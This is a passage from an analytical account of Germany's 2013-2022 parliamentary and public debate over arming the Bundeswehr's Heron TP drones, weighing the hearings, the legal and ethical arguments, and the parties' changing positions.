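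### The charge that it was an alibi

In parliamentary questions that the government answered on 7 October 2020, the Left Party called the series an "Alibi-Veranstaltung", an event held for show. The party's main complaints were that the ministry had not heard civilian victims of other countries' drone strikes or invited former members of the US drone programme who now warn against it, and that nobody had been allowed to discuss the missiles themselves, which the Left called the elephant in the room.

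The ministry had answered the first two complaints in July by saying that the debate was solely about arming the Bundeswehr's drones, that the Bundeswehr is bound by law and answers to parliament, and that it would use the drones only under strict national principles. This answer has some merit, because a witness to an American strike in a country where the United States had no parliamentary mandate can tell members of the Bundestag little about how a German crew would behave under such a mandate.

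But the ministry did not follow this rule itself. Its report contrasts the German practice of stationing crews in the area of operations with that of some other nations. It also draws on studies that found depression, addiction and exhaustion among drone crews. No German crew had fired a missile from a drone, so the ministry had to rely on foreign experience to learn how doing so affects crews. It accepted written evidence of that experience, and a former American operator could have described it in person at little extra cost.

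When the Left pressed the point about victims, the government replied in October that avoiding civilian casualties had been an essential part of the debate from the start, and that the report documented this with great sensitivity and clarity. The Left had asked who took part in the debate, but the government described what was discussed.

The complaint about the missiles was the most serious because the public could not check the properties on which the ministry's argument depended. The ministry argued in its report that a small, adjustable warhead would spare civilians in built-up areas, and said this had been a major reason for choosing the Heron TP. But when the Left asked how heavy the missile was and how far a crew could adjust its explosive force, the ministry again cited Israeli secrecy.

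The Left overstated its case about the choice of guests, since the ministry is unlikely to have wanted only friendly voices. Church representatives were at the opening panel, and the ministry's website also carried slides by Becker, a lawyer involved in a lawsuit against Germany over the American air base at Ramstein. The slides set out demands that Germany use its own staff to check each American strike beforehand and, if Washington refused, close the base to the United States.

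The stronger objection is that the ministry controlled the process. It wanted the missiles, chose the guests, ran the events, wrote the summary and then recommended the purchase. In a committee hearing, different people do these tasks, and members who oppose the project can ask questions and name some of the experts.

The Left also asked whether the series counted as the assessment that the coalition agreement required. The government replied only that the debate had contributed substantially to showing the full range of views in society before parliament decided. It said it planned no further events, had no timetable for the vote, and could need up to twelve months to prepare the purchase for the budget committee. But a proposal for the missiles existed by December, so the ministry had either worked quickly or started early.

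### The civil society hearing of 16 September 2020

A coalition of peace and civil liberties groups responded with an online hearing, open to anyone who registered. Its members argued that supporters from the Bundeswehr's own circles had dominated the ministry's debate, and that organisations that had worked on drones for years were missing from it. The programme is in Neue Entspannungspolitik's *Online-Hearing “Kampfdrohnen für die Bundeswehr?”* (2020).

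Reiner Braun of the International Peace Bureau introduced five speakers:

- Susanne Grabenhorst, from the doctors' movement against nuclear war, IPPNW
- Claudia Haydt, from the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, which had also supplied Marischka in 2014
- Hans-Jörg Kreowski, from an association of computer scientists for peace
- Elsa Rassbach, from the German campaign against armed drones
- Andreas Schüller, from the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights

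After questions, three members of the Bundestag joined them: Karl-Heinz Brunner (SPD), Andrej Hunko (the Left) and Katja Keul (Greens). A second discussion followed.

This panel was more one-sided than the ministry's. It included no soldier and nobody from the CDU, CSU, FDP or AfD, all of which wanted the drones armed. But the organisers never presented it as the coalition's legal and ethical assessment, and it had a computer scientist and a human rights organisation, which the 2014 panel did not. Hunko, one of the members who had put the Left's questions to the government, was already convinced. Brunner mattered more because he dealt with the air force and arms control for the SPD group on the defence committee, and the coalition could not approve the missiles without the SPD's votes.

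### The defence committee's hearing of 5 October 2020

The SPD did not accept the ministry's report as final and insisted on another public hearing. The hearing's title followed the 2018 coalition agreement almost word for word. It therefore left out security policy, one of the four subjects in 2014, and covered only "remotely piloted" aircraft. According to SWP, the hearing was based on the ministry's report, so the members started from a document in which the ministry had already recommended arming the drones.

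One of the experts was Christian Marxsen, a lawyer at the Max-Planck-Institut für ausländisches öffentliches Recht und Völkerrecht in Heidelberg. His written statement, the institute's *Völkerrechtliche, verfassungsrechtliche und ethische Bewertung einer möglichen Bewaffnung ferngeführter, unbemannter Luftfahrzeugsysteme*, deals only with drones under human control. He left out automatic weapons because they were not part of the discussion. He was right about the hearing's scope, and anyone using its record for guidance on autonomous weapons has to take that limit into account.

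Frey complains that the session went over familiar positions and put soldiers' safety ahead of the protection of civilians, human control, ethical doubts and the risk of sliding towards autonomous weapons. He was campaigning against the purchase and may have had little patience with the other side. But protecting soldiers had long been the main argument for armed drones. Franke and Scheidt (2020) found that the Bundeswehr and the government still relied on it in 2020, as they had at the beginning of the debate.

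Opponents outside the hearing expected to lose. In *Deutsche Kampfdrohnen in zwei Jahren bereit für Tötungseinsätze?* (2020), the campaign network Attac announced a protest near the Bundestag for half past one that day and warned that the SPD might use the hearing to declare the promised debate finished.

The SPD's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, said on television afterwards that the group could agree to armed drones if the rules limited them to protecting soldiers on the ground. Forum DL21 (2020) reported that the SPD members of the defence committee now supported arming drones, despite the party executive's 2013 decision against it.

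The experts probably did not change the minds of Felgentreu, Brunner and Gabriela Heinrich, a deputy leader of the SPD group. On 2 July, the day before the ministry's report, the three had already written to the other SPD members with a list of conditions for agreeing to arm the drones. The list included a ban on extrajudicial killing, a rejection of fully automated drones, and a control station in the country of deployment. The hearing gave them a public occasion to move from those conditions to a provisional yes. In the weeks that followed, the SPD's branches in Berlin and Baden-Württemberg came out against arming.

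| | Committee hearing, June 2014 | Ministry consultation, May to July 2020 | Civil society hearing, September 2020 | Committee hearing, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Defence committee | Defence ministry, which wanted the drones armed | Peace and rights groups, which did not | Defence committee, at the SPD's insistence |
| Speakers | Soldiers' association, three lawyers, two researchers, a general, the armed forces commissioner, a campaigner | Officers, ministry leaders, defence experts, lawyers, church representatives | Five campaigners and specialists, then three members from the SPD, Left and Greens | Experts, with the law of remotely piloted drones among the subjects |
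| Part for the public | Watching, after registration | Watching online; questions by email, Twitter and chat | Attending online, after registration; question rounds | Watching |
| What came next | Two days later the minister backs a drone that can carry weapons | The ministry's report recommends arming | The committee hears experts three weeks later | SPD defence politicians signal a conditional yes |

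The committee could have let the public do more. That same autumn, the Bundestag's office for technology assessment held an expert discussion on autonomous weapons. Only members of the Bundestag could join the discussion, but its programme, TAB (2020), announced a live broadcast on the parliament's television channel and an online platform where anyone could put questions to the experts. Parliament thus had a tested way to take outside questions on autonomous weapons, the more distant subject, while it was deciding about the drones it already had on lease.

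### Those who came in late, or through one party

The ministry had declined to invite the former American drone personnel, but two veterans who had worked with the US drone programme while in the military, Lisa Ling and Cian Westmoreland, spoke in a private online meeting for members and staff of the SPD group on 3 December 2020. Their invitation, *Should Germany Arm Its Military Drones?* (Ling and Westmoreland, 2020), refers to the "legal ambiguity and questionable outcomes" they had witnessed. According to Attac (2020), Rassbach arranged the meeting and Brunner forwarded the invitation to his colleagues. Ling and Westmoreland urged the members not to arm drones at that time.

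The SPD withheld its consent later that month. The meeting may have strengthened some members' doubts, but the party already had other reasons and plenty of internal opposition, so the decision cannot safely be credited to the two witnesses. They gave evidence to only one parliamentary group, behind closed doors, so CDU and CSU members could not question them and voters could not judge how well they answered.

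Norbert Walter-Borjans, the SPD's co-leader, justified the refusal by saying there had not been enough debate. He had no seat in the Bundestag, and the SPD members of the defence committee who had attended the hearing disagreed with him. So did many specialists. Franke (2021), in *Drohnenkrieg*, wrote that experts had murmured at the claim, because hardly any security topic had been discussed so intensively in Germany for years.

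Both claims could be right. Germans had talked about armed drones a great deal in newspapers, at conferences and in parliament. But few formal events were held as part of what was supposed to be the coalition's assessment, and they mostly heard from people whose views the members already knew. Die Linke (2020) added that, according to polls, a clear majority of the population rejected armed drones. At all four events, ordinary citizens could only watch or submit questions.

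The SPD's executive responded to the party's own complaint by setting up a project group on 15 March 2021 under the former justice minister Herta Däubler-Gmelin. Its 13 members included politicians and outside experts: a captain representing the soldiers' association, a peace researcher from Bonn, an international lawyer from Potsdam and a specialist from the government-backed centre for peace operations. It met five times in just over six months under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The party-affiliated Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung held one public discussion for the group, on 2 June. The group's list included questions that mostly critics had raised at the earlier events, such as whether troops with an armed drone overhead would simply take greater risks, and how drones affect the people who live beneath them.

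## The legal and ethical arguments, and how well they held up

Franke and Scheidt (2020), in *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte*, wrote that by the summer of 2020 nobody was adding new arguments and hardly anyone was changing sides. The two sides agreed on more than their public dispute suggested. Even lawyers who were sceptical of the purchase accepted that international law does not ban armed drones, and some opponents called the protection of soldiers a weighty argument. The sides disagreed about how much better armed drones protect soldiers than drones that carry only cameras, and about who would bear the consequences.

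### Protecting soldiers

Königshaus (2014), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, made the best case for arming the drones. As the commissioner who handled soldiers' complaints, he treated a gap in their equipment as a matter of their rights. He argued that a state that sends soldiers into danger must spare them any risk it could avoid at reasonable cost. He also explained why an unarmed drone with a fighter jet on call is a poor substitute. The drone has to leave the airspace before a jet or a howitzer can fire, so the soldiers lose much of their view of the ground when they need it, and children may wander into the area before the shot comes. The crew of an armed drone could keep watching and then decide whether to fire.

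Soldiers had told Königshaus that many German operations in Afghanistan would have been impossible without an ally's armed drone overhead. This is probably the best evidence in the debate that the weapon was useful, because it concerns missions that troops carried out. It also bears on whether troops under an armed drone take greater risks, which the SPD's project group was still asking in 2021. If the drone made operations possible that commanders would otherwise have called off, then some of the added protection allowed extra missions instead of reducing casualties.

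The supporters' favourite examples were weaker, since all of them had ended well without armed drones. In July 2014 von der Leyen told the Bundestag how 441 soldiers in 119 vehicles had withdrawn from the camp at Kunduz, driving for two days through terrain that was hard to observe. Drones flew over the convoy and nobody attacked it. The defence researcher Wolfgang Koch retold the story in epd-Dokumentation's *Braucht die Bundeswehr bewaffnete Drohnen?* (2014), the proceedings of a Protestant study day. Karl Müllner, then head of the air force, had watched a German patrol run into an ambush in Afghanistan. With the help of pictures from a Heron drone, the soldiers held off the attackers, who hid their weapons and left. Müllner argued in *Kontroversen der Militärethik & Sicherheitskultur* (2014), a journal from zebis, the Catholic Church's centre for military ethics, that the patrol could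 not have beaten a more determined attack without armed air support.

The ministry's main example, the rocket attack on the Kunduz camp on 31 August 2019, is the same kind of case, since a warning from an unarmed drone had kept everyone there unhurt. The effect of a missile would have depended on when it was fired, and the ministry did not say how long the launcher had been in view.

If the crew had fired while the Taliban were still setting up, the strike might have prevented the whole attack, but first somebody had to recognise hostile intent, identify the men and judge the danger to anyone living nearby. The decision could have been quick, because the ministry's principles waive an officer's usual approval in self-defence. A missile fired after the first impacts might have spared the camp some of the eight rockets, provided that the Taliban launched them one at a time. After the last rocket,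 a missile could only have destroyed the launcher and killed the men around it, which might have prevented a later attack.

The ministry claimed only that an armed drone could have reduced the danger, which is fair. But its example most clearly shows how much a camera and a warning can do on their own.

Critics responded to such cases by pointing out that enemy action had killed no German soldier since 2014. The lack of missiles was therefore not causing German deaths at the time, but this doesn't prove that the gap was harmless. The Bundeswehr had ended its combat mission in Afghanistan in 2014 and exposed fewer soldiers to ambushes there, and the four rockets that landed inside a camp could easily have killed someone. Franke and Scheidt described the dispute more usefully. They wrote that nobody questioned that an armed drone protects the troops beneath it, and that critics asked at most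 whether Germany's current missions needed one and whether allies already supplied it.

The ministry replied that its partners had few armed drones and often needed them elsewhere. It gave no figure for how many German requests had gone unanswered, so members of the Bundestag could not tell how large the shortfall was. The question also fell under security policy, which the coalition had dropped from its list of subjects to review in 2018.

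Two experts at the 2014 hearing thought the argument that armed drones protect soldiers was too powerful. Schörnig (2014), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, accepted that people whom the state sends into danger can expect a high degree of protection. He argued that this does not settle the matter, because every military advantage protects one's own side somehow, so the argument could justify any purchase. Marischka (2014), in *Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung des Verteidigungsausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages*, spoke for a campaign of nearly 150 organisations. He predicted that once a German soldier had died and people were saying that an armed drone would have saved him, hardly any politician could refuse the weapon. He wanted parliament to refuse it beforehand, which amounts to deciding before the strongest evidence against the decision can arrive. The Bundestag's committees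 later approved the missiles without any such death.

### Precision and civilian deaths

The ministry also argued that armed drones would spare civilians. Opponents pointed to the American strikes in Pakistan, where published counts of civilian deaths differed. Schörnig compared two of these counts in June 2014. The Long War Journal, an American outlet that he called conservative, estimated that civilians were about 5.7 per cent of the people drones had killed in Pakistan since 2006. The British Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for 2004 to 2014 put the share between 11 and 41 per cent.

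The width of the Bureau's range comes from how it is calculated. The Bureau published low and high estimates of both civilian deaths and total deaths. If, for example, it had estimated 40 to 100 civilians among 250 to 400 dead, dividing the lowest civilian figure by the highest total would give 10 per cent, and dividing the highest civilian figure by the lowest total would give 40 per cent. If the estimates are sound, the real civilian share lies between the two percentages.

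This does not explain why even the Bureau's lowest share is almost twice the Long War Journal's. The two counts begin in different years, which may account for part of the gap. Franke and Scheidt add that the data are poor and that political interests can affect how people count. The law also makes casualties harder to classify, so two organisations can record different numbers for the same strike. Stefan Oeter, an international lawyer, pointed out in zebis that irregular fighters formally belong to the civilian population and lose their protection only by taking a direct part in hostilities.

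Whichever count is better, the share of civilians among the dead does not measure a weapon's precision, and it leaves out how many people a jet would have killed in the same place. Schörnig argued that Pakistan was close to the ideal case for a drone, because in a targeted killing the crew can circle for hours and choose the best moment. So the strikes there could not show how accurate the same aircraft would be in the middle of a firefight, where the Bundeswehr wanted to use it. He concluded that greater precision was plausible in theory but unproven in practice.

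Franke and Scheidt wrote that civilians die in air strikes because equipment fails, information is wrong, something unexpected happens, or commanders accept the deaths to achieve a military aim. They found hardly any evidence of equipment failure. Orders mattered a great deal. British drone crews in Afghanistan, who worked under a policy of zero civilian casualties, killed far fewer civilians per mission than the Americans did in Pakistan. Weapon size also mattered. The standard weapon on a combat jet is a 250-kilogram bomb, which is too large for most situations, but commanders sometimes accept the damage because the alternative is to send no help.

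The argument that orders decide how many civilians die is a good answer to anyone who reads the Pakistan figures as a forecast for Germany. The ministry made the same point briefly when it reported the inspector general's view that other countries' practice was not the standard. But if the argument is right, protecting civilians depends on the rules of engagement, which the ministry keeps classified so that enemies cannot adapt to them. Members of the Bundestag could read the 15 principles of 2020 but had to take the rest on trust. Franke and Scheidt said so openly and asked for that trust.

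Speed can also be an advantage or a risk. Franke and Scheidt saw it as an advantage of drones, because less can change on the ground between spotting a target and hitting it. Oeter thought that the less time an officer has between identifying a suspected fighter and firing, the more likely he is to misread what he sees. One of his examples was the air strike near Kunduz in September 2009, when a German colonel had American jets bomb two fuel tankers stuck in a river and killed many civilians. Müllner cited the same strike to show that officers need better information.

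They can all be right, depending on what the crew did beforehand. A quick shot helps a crew that has followed the same men all morning and already knows whom it is looking at, but not one that has just turned its camera towards an ambush. Dickow (2014), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, noted that supporters were claiming both long observation and the ability to switch to a new target at short notice as advantages.

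His main objection was that an accurate missile spares the people standing around the man it hits but does not make him a lawful target. Soldiers must first establish that he is a fighter, and accuracy matters only after that. The ministry's 2020 report partly answered this objection by treating the two steps separately. It credited the drone's cameras with helping crews tell fighters from civilians, and the small warhead with limiting the damage. Dickow had doubted the claim about cameras six years earlier, because more sensor data also bring more errors and misreadings.

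### Dickow's convoy

Dickow also devised a case set in an imaginary country with an internal armed conflict. Attackers strike a UN patrol in a village, fail, and flee in civilian vehicles towards a larger town a few dozen kilometres away, in a region the war has not reached. The crew of an armed drone that was flying over the village follows the cars. The men no longer threaten anyone at that moment, but the commander wants to prevent future attacks. Other traffic makes a strike impossible at first. Just before the town the traffic thins out, and the officer judges that he can fire before the men disappear among the houses.

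This would hardly happen with a manned jet, which would arrive too late or need too long to find the cars. The armed drone makes it possible to attack after the fight is over, in a place that had nothing to do with it. Dickow added that although the crew has watched the whole drive, it must decide in the minute when the road happens to be clear, with no time to check whether these are still the same cars or who has got in or out on the way. This undermines the claim about patient observation.

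He left open whether such a strike would be legal, and the ministry's 2020 principles do not clearly rule it out. In an armed conflict, a German crew may attack any legitimate military target. Whether fleeing attackers qualify depends on the disputed law about who counts as a fighter. The crew may use force against anyone else only to avert an imminent danger to life. Otherwise the principles rely on procedure. An officer, usually a major or above, has to approve the shot with a legal adviser, a higher-ranking officer has to decide when civilian deaths are more likely, and the crew has to break off if the target turns out not to be military. These rules are sensible, but either the cars would reach the town while people were applying them or the officer would hurry.

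Schörnig had suggested a tighter rule in 2014, under which states could bind themselves to use armed drones only to protect their own troops in close air support, meaning strikes that support soldiers fighting on the ground. Both detailed examples in the ministry's report, a camp and a convoy, are defensive in this way, but the report's principles allow attacks on any lawful target in an armed conflict. Members convinced by the examples were therefore being offered a wider permission than the examples illustrated.

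Königshaus did not share the fear that force would spread. He saw no inclination among German politicians or officers to use force lightly, and he trusted the mandate to set limits. The mandate does fix an area of operations, and a German crew could not follow the cars beyond it. But Dickow's town could easily lie inside that area, because Dickow was worried about places that a mandate covers but the fighting has not yet reached.

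### The duty to arm, and the reply

Ten days after the 2014 hearing, the newspaper FAZ published an article by the international lawyer Stefan Talmon titled "Die Pflicht zur Drohne" (the duty to have the drone). Marxsen's *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung* cites it for the view that Germany is legally obliged to arm its drones. The argument is that the European Convention on Human Rights and the Basic Law require the state to protect life, that this duty covers soldiers it sends abroad, and that armed drones protect them.

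Marxsen accepted that the state has a duty to protect its soldiers but rejected the conclusion that it must therefore give them armed drones. States have wide discretion over how they do this, and the law does not prescribe any particular equipment. Moreover, a protective vest affects only the soldier who wears it, while a missile protects him by being fired at other people, who also have rights.

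This seems the better view, because if the duty required the most protective equipment available, courts would end up controlling the defence budget. The ministry never claimed such a duty. It wrote that soldiers are entitled to equipment that lets them do their job with a high level of protection, which is a political claim that sounds like a legal one.

Marxsen was just as clear that the law does not ban armed drones. As Oeter had explained, the law of war regulates weapons far more than the aircraft that carry them, and jets and helicopters already fire the same kinds of guided missiles as drones. The ministry was right on this point, which took up most of the legal chapter of its report.

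### Would Germany fight more often?

Marxsen treated the absence of a ban on armed drones as the starting point of the legal assessment. He expected the drones to make it easier for politicians to approve missions, because they would expect fewer German deaths. He also expected allies to ask for German help more often once the Bundeswehr could do more, and he thought the German government found it hard to refuse them even when it doubted that a mission was legal. In 2003 the government let the United States keep using its bases in Germany during the Iraq war, citing NATO obligations. In 2015 it joined the campaign against Islamic State in Syria after the attacks in Paris. Marxsen regards the Syrian mission as a breach of the prohibition on the use of force, because he considers the Paris attacks very grave crimes but not an armed attack under the UN Charter. He cites Talmon, among other lawyers,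 in support, but concedes that others disagree, including the Bundestag's research service.

He concluded that a country with this record should not give itself another means of repeating it. He also expected crews to use explosive weapons more often. According to the ministry, air support was often scarce and slow to arrive, so crews would probably fire a missile already overhead in cases where soldiers now manage without one.

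Among supporters, Franke and Scheidt answered that drones cannot occupy territory or fight other aircraft, and that someone has to launch and service them near the area of operations, so a war would still need soldiers on the spot. They cited a 2016 study by Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, which found that drones make counter-terrorist strikes easier and so potentially more likely, but that their effect on wars between states is unclear. They also cited Beauchamp and Savulescu's argument that lower risk would make governments more willing to intervene for humanitarian reasons too. Since the Bundestag must approve every mission, they thought the fear of a war-hungry parliament came more from distrust of politics than from drones themselves.

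They also had figures showing that British drone crews in Afghanistan fired on only 7 per cent of their flights. This is evidence against the idea that operators are trigger-happy, though the same restrictive British policy may partly explain the low rate.

Marxsen's example of Syria does not clearly support his argument. Germany joined that campaign with reconnaissance jets and a tanker aircraft when it had no armed drones, so pressure from allies was effective without them. One could also argue that allies would have asked Germany to carry out strikes if it had had armed drones. One case can't prove either reading. His argument is still a reasonable suspicion about political incentives, but it applies to most capabilities that make an army more useful to its allies.

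In its report, the ministry answered half of this objection, the charge that drone crews would fire more readily. It did not discuss whether governments and parliaments would send troops abroad more readily, although this was the first argument listed by Marischka's campaign, which began in 2013.

The government was firmest about extrajudicial killing, which it ruled out under any circumstances. But Marischka had written that German authorities were passing on the mobile phone data of terrorism suspects and contributing to joint lists of people to capture or kill. A promise about how the Bundeswehr will use its own drones does not cover such help to others. Franke and Scheidt, who supported the government's legal position, admitted that the government often avoided a clear statement on American strikes. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on Iraqi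 soil. Within ten days the Bundestag's research service had judged the strike legally doubtful, but the government did not say so in public.

### Who could check afterwards

The German answer to most of these fears was that the Bundestag controls the army. Marxsen found that no court fully reviews the legality of what the Bundestag approves. In September 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a case about the Syrian mission. In proceedings of that type, the judges examine only whether the government respected the Bundestag's right to take part in the decision, not whether the mission complies with international law. In September 2020, less than three weeks before Marxsen submitted his statement, parliament's legal affairs committee recommended rejecting a bill to let the court examine that as well.

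Members of the Bundestag consider the law when they vote on a mandate, but most belong to the governing parties, so voting against a mission would mean opposing their own ministers. Marxsen did not think their review could replace an independent judge.

People injured by a German strike are in a weaker position still. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the strike on the tankers near Kunduz, that victims of German military operations abroad cannot claim damages from the state under the law on official liability. They can in principle go to the administrative courts, but Marxsen thought most of them could not overcome the practical hurdles. He proposed that if parliament armed the drones, it should also set up independent bodies to hear such complaints. He added that this would create little extra work if the ministry was right that its crews would act lawfully.

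The ministry's principles covered criminal responsibility. A superior must refer a case to the public prosecutor as soon as there are initial grounds to suspect a crime, and commanders are responsible for their own failures of supervision. Müllner had written in 2014 that no investigation into the use of weapons on missions had ever led to charges against a German soldier. He took this as a sign of how carefully soldiers behave, but it could also mean that prosecutors can rarely build a case on evidence from a war zone.

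The ministry's report does not mention compensation or any review of a mission's legality. The ministry finished the report nearly three months before Marxsen wrote, so it could not have responded to him. But it could have addressed the Kunduz judgment, which was almost four years old by then.

### The churches and the transfer of risk

Lawyers at least agreed on the starting point, which the churches found harder to do. According to the ethicist Bernhard Koch in zebis, senior Catholic bishops helped start the German debate by criticising the ministry's plans. Königshaus described the position of the Catholic military bishop, Franz-Josef Overbeck, and the church's commission Justitia et Pax as more mixed. They acknowledged that armed drones can prevent or at least reduce a force's own losses in battle, and Königshaus wrote that many soldiers were grateful for this. He still found that the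 churches' objections took too little account of the dignity of soldiers.

The Protestant Church held its study day in Berlin on 25 September 2014 because its council wanted to form a judgement on the purchase of armed drones. The programme, published in epd-Dokumentation, was broader than the defence committee's three months earlier. It included theologians, an international lawyer, a computer scientist, an arms economist, a physicist from the campaign against autonomous weapons, and a brigadier general who called armed drones a sensible addition.

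Wolfgang Koch, who worked at a Fraunhofer research institute, argued that armed drones were nothing morally new. His examples were David, who killed Goliath from a distance with a sling, and the crossbow, which the Second Lateran Council condemned in 1139 with little practical effect. He suspected that people who disliked drones were clinging to an ideal of chivalrous combat, and he proposed the police as a better model. On that model, soldiers with a mandate enforce the law against people who break it and, like police officers, must answer for any wrong they do.

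The comparison with the police helps his opponents more than he intended. When a German police officer shoots someone by mistake, prosecutors can reach the scene and the family can sue the state for damages. Marxsen complained that victims of a German strike abroad have no such claim to damages. In a war zone, prosecutors often cannot reach the scene either. Wolfgang Koch also hoped that engineers could build the rules of engagement into the drone's software, so that the machine would largely prevent unlawful shots. That is already a step towards autonomy, which Schörnig and Dickow feared would follow once drones were armed.

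Bernhard Koch raised the hardest question in the ethical debate, which was whether soldiers may shift every risk away from themselves when taking risks is part of their profession. He took the question from the British sociologist Martin Shaw, who wrote in 2005 that Western states fight wars of risk transfer, reducing the danger to their own soldiers and shifting some of it to others. Koch accepted that soldiers who defend victims of terrorism do not forfeit their own right to life, and that this is a reason to give them the best protection. He left open how drones would redistribute the danger, writing that research on this had scarcely begun.

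In the Kunduz attack, a missile aimed at the launcher would have lowered the risk to the soldiers in the camp, who already had a warning, but it would have endangered anyone living or working near the launcher, who would have had none. Whether firing it would have been right depends on how close those people were and how much danger the soldiers still faced, and the ministry published neither.

Koch was asking about bystanders, but supporters mostly answered an easier objection, that soldiers owed the Taliban a fair fight, which hardly anyone at the hearings had raised. Müllner called it deeply immoral and cynical to demand that soldiers accept more risk in order to protect the enemy. Königshaus saw no merit in a soldier exposing himself to avoidable danger for the sake of chivalry. Both arguments are convincing on that point.

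The BMVg recorded his concern correctly, writing that critics found it ethically questionable to reduce the risk to soldiers if the danger to uninvolved people grew. Its direct reply, that the crews are conscientious and work close to the troops, answers the charge of carelessness but does not address the transfer of risk. The small warhead is the better reply, because it can reduce the danger to both soldiers and bystanders when a drone replaces a jet. It does not help when a drone carries out a strike that would not have happened before.

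### Crews, and people under the drones

Distance does not seem to make killing easy. Franke and Scheidt quote an experienced German pilot who had flown both the Tornado jet and drones. He had three seconds to recognise a target in the jet, but with the drone, he said, after ten minutes you have a feeling for the man and can see that he has a wife and children. Brandon Bryant, a former American drone operator, said the work had left him feeling removed from humanity. Staff at a military hospital in the United States told Königshaus that drone crews suffered especially, because they have to watch a strike to the end and see the results.

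The ministry accepted that firing from a drone can cause moral injury, the harm of acting against one's own conscience. It promised rest periods, training and talks with psychologists after a strike, but added that post-traumatic stress disorder is rather rare among drone crews and less common than among pilots in the area of operations. A month earlier, Franke and Scheidt had written that the first American studies showed post-traumatic stress among drone crews, possibly more often than among pilots of manned aircraft. They warned that the data were too thin for a verdict and might not apply to other countries. Their statement is more careful than the ministry's. Most American crews also fly from home and return to their families after a shift, while German crews were to work in the area of operations.

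The ministry had not invited former American operators, but it heard from German crews about the strain of sitting in a container and watching their comrades come under fire, "condemned to watch", as they put it. Arming the drone would end that strain but expose crews to the strain of killing remotely.

Dickow cited research by human rights organisations in the borderlands of Afghanistan and Pakistan, where residents could see and hear armed drones and lived under constant threat, whether or not they sympathised with the Taliban. He feared that living this way drives people towards the other side, creating new enemies. He also knew of no evidence that a permanent threat from the air deters insurgents from attacking.

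The ministry claimed in 2020, without offering evidence, that the suspicion of an armed drone overhead can deter an enemy. In the same chapter, it listed the drone's low visibility as a strength. A crew can fly high to stay unnoticed or low to be noticed, but flying low to frighten fighters also frightens everyone else nearby.

The ministry made a concession on this objection in the annex to its report, not in the chapter on ethics. The seventh of its 15 principles requires anyone who plans or carries out an operation with armed drones to take into account the psychological effects on civilians, in particular how long the drones stay and how large an area they cover. Few of the critics' points became written rules. This principle sets no maximum for either time or area, and it leaves the weighing to the officers who want to fly the drone.

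## How the parties reached their positions, 2013 to 2022

In the 2017 election, the parties that wanted armed drones (the CDU/CSU, the FDP and the AfD) won 420 of the Bundestag's 709 seats, but they never used that majority before the 2021 election. Coalition partners in Germany usually promise not to vote against each other, and the CDU/CSU kept that promise to its partner, the SPD. The CDU also refused to work with the AfD, without which the CDU/CSU and the FDP were 29 votes short of a majority.

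The SPD, the smaller governing party, could block the missiles, and after the 2021 election the next coalition would decide. The parties changed the outcome twice, in December 2020 and November 2021, both times outside the committee that had heard the experts.

| Party | 2013 | December 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | For, as an option | For | For |
| FDP | Votes against the Left's proposed ban | For | For |
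| AfD | Not in the Bundestag | For | For |
| The Left | Against | Against | Against |
| Greens | Against | Against | For, with conditions |
| SPD | Asks for a review, then rejects the purchase | Withholds consent and asks for more debate | For, with conditions |

### The parties that held their positions

According to a Bundestag committee report, the sponsors of one motion for arming drones argued that members of parliament who send soldiers abroad owe them the best possible protection. They added that the Bundeswehr could spot a threat from the air but could not attack it in real time. Henning Otte, the CDU's defence spokesman, called it "immoral" to deny soldiers this technology, as reported in DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020).

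Defence minister Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer (CDU) made her proposal sound narrower than it was. AFP's *German government at odds over armed drones* (2021) quotes her as saying that her ministry's principles allowed the Bundeswehr to use armed drones only defensively, to protect its own people. But the principles let a crew attack any lawful military target in an armed conflict. Her party colleague Roderich Kiesewetter told Dempsey (2021), in *Why Germany's Soldiers Are Denied Armed Drones*, that the drones should be used exclusively to protect troops against armed attacks and that "it would be that simple". If the ministry had written that limit into its principles, the SPD would have had less to object to.

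The FDP was in opposition until 2021 and could press for armed drones without having to consider a coalition partner. Shephard Media's *German armed UAV plans spiked by parliament* reports that the Bundestag voted down one FDP motion to buy or lease them. The FDP tried again during the budget debate of December 2020. The AfD also wanted the drones armed, but the CDU would not rely on AfD votes for a majority.

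The Left had called for a ban since 2012. Its co-leader Janine Wissler ruled out Bundeswehr deployments of any kind, according to Internationale Politik Quarterly's *Insecurity Policy* (2021), so the argument that drones protect soldiers abroad would carry little weight with her. In its September 2020 motion, the party complained that the public had hardly noticed the ministry's consultation, but it still wanted the Bundestag to reject the weapons on the basis of that consultation.

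### How the SPD agreed and then withdrew

The SPD's defence specialists signalled their agreement after the hearing of 5 October 2020. In November their spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, asked the ministry to prepare the proposal, reportedly with the backing of Rolf Mützenich, the SPD's leader in the Bundestag. The ministry had a purchase contract ready and hoped for approval before Christmas.

Opposition was growing in the party's branches. Zimmermann and Budweg (2020), in *Militärische Drohnen einschränken*, asked the Berlin SPD to reject armed drones on principle, and it did. The campaigner Elsa Rassbach, in the second part of Mottern's *We Won* (2020), says 84 per cent of delegates supported the rejection. Zimmermann and Budweg argued that strikes so far had killed many civilians. They also wanted to forbid foreign forces from controlling armed drones from German soil, so part of their complaint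 was about American practice, which a decision on five German aircraft could not change.

The Baden-Württemberg branch and the party's organisation for members over 60 also opposed the purchase. Lothar Binding, a member of the Bundestag, wrote against it in the party newspaper, and opponents sent the parliamentary group a letter with a list of signatures, according to Forum DL21.

After that, things moved quickly:

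- **7 December:** The parliamentary group discussed written arguments from the two American veterans whom some of its members had met online four days earlier.
- **In the following days:** Norbert Walter-Borjans, the party's co-leader, objected publicly. He called the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" extremely thin, and said the Bundestag had not debated the matter enough.
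- **By 14 December:** The finance ministry, under the SPD's Olaf Scholz, had held back the procurement paper, so the budget committee could not vote that week as planned.
- **15 December:** The SPD group voted to put off the decision until there had been more debate. Felgentreu resigned as defence spokesman, announcing it on Twitter, as Berlin Gegen Krieg's *German Government Coalition In Turmoil After Social Democratic Party Decide Against Armed* (2020) recounts. His deputy, Siemtje Möller, succeeded him.

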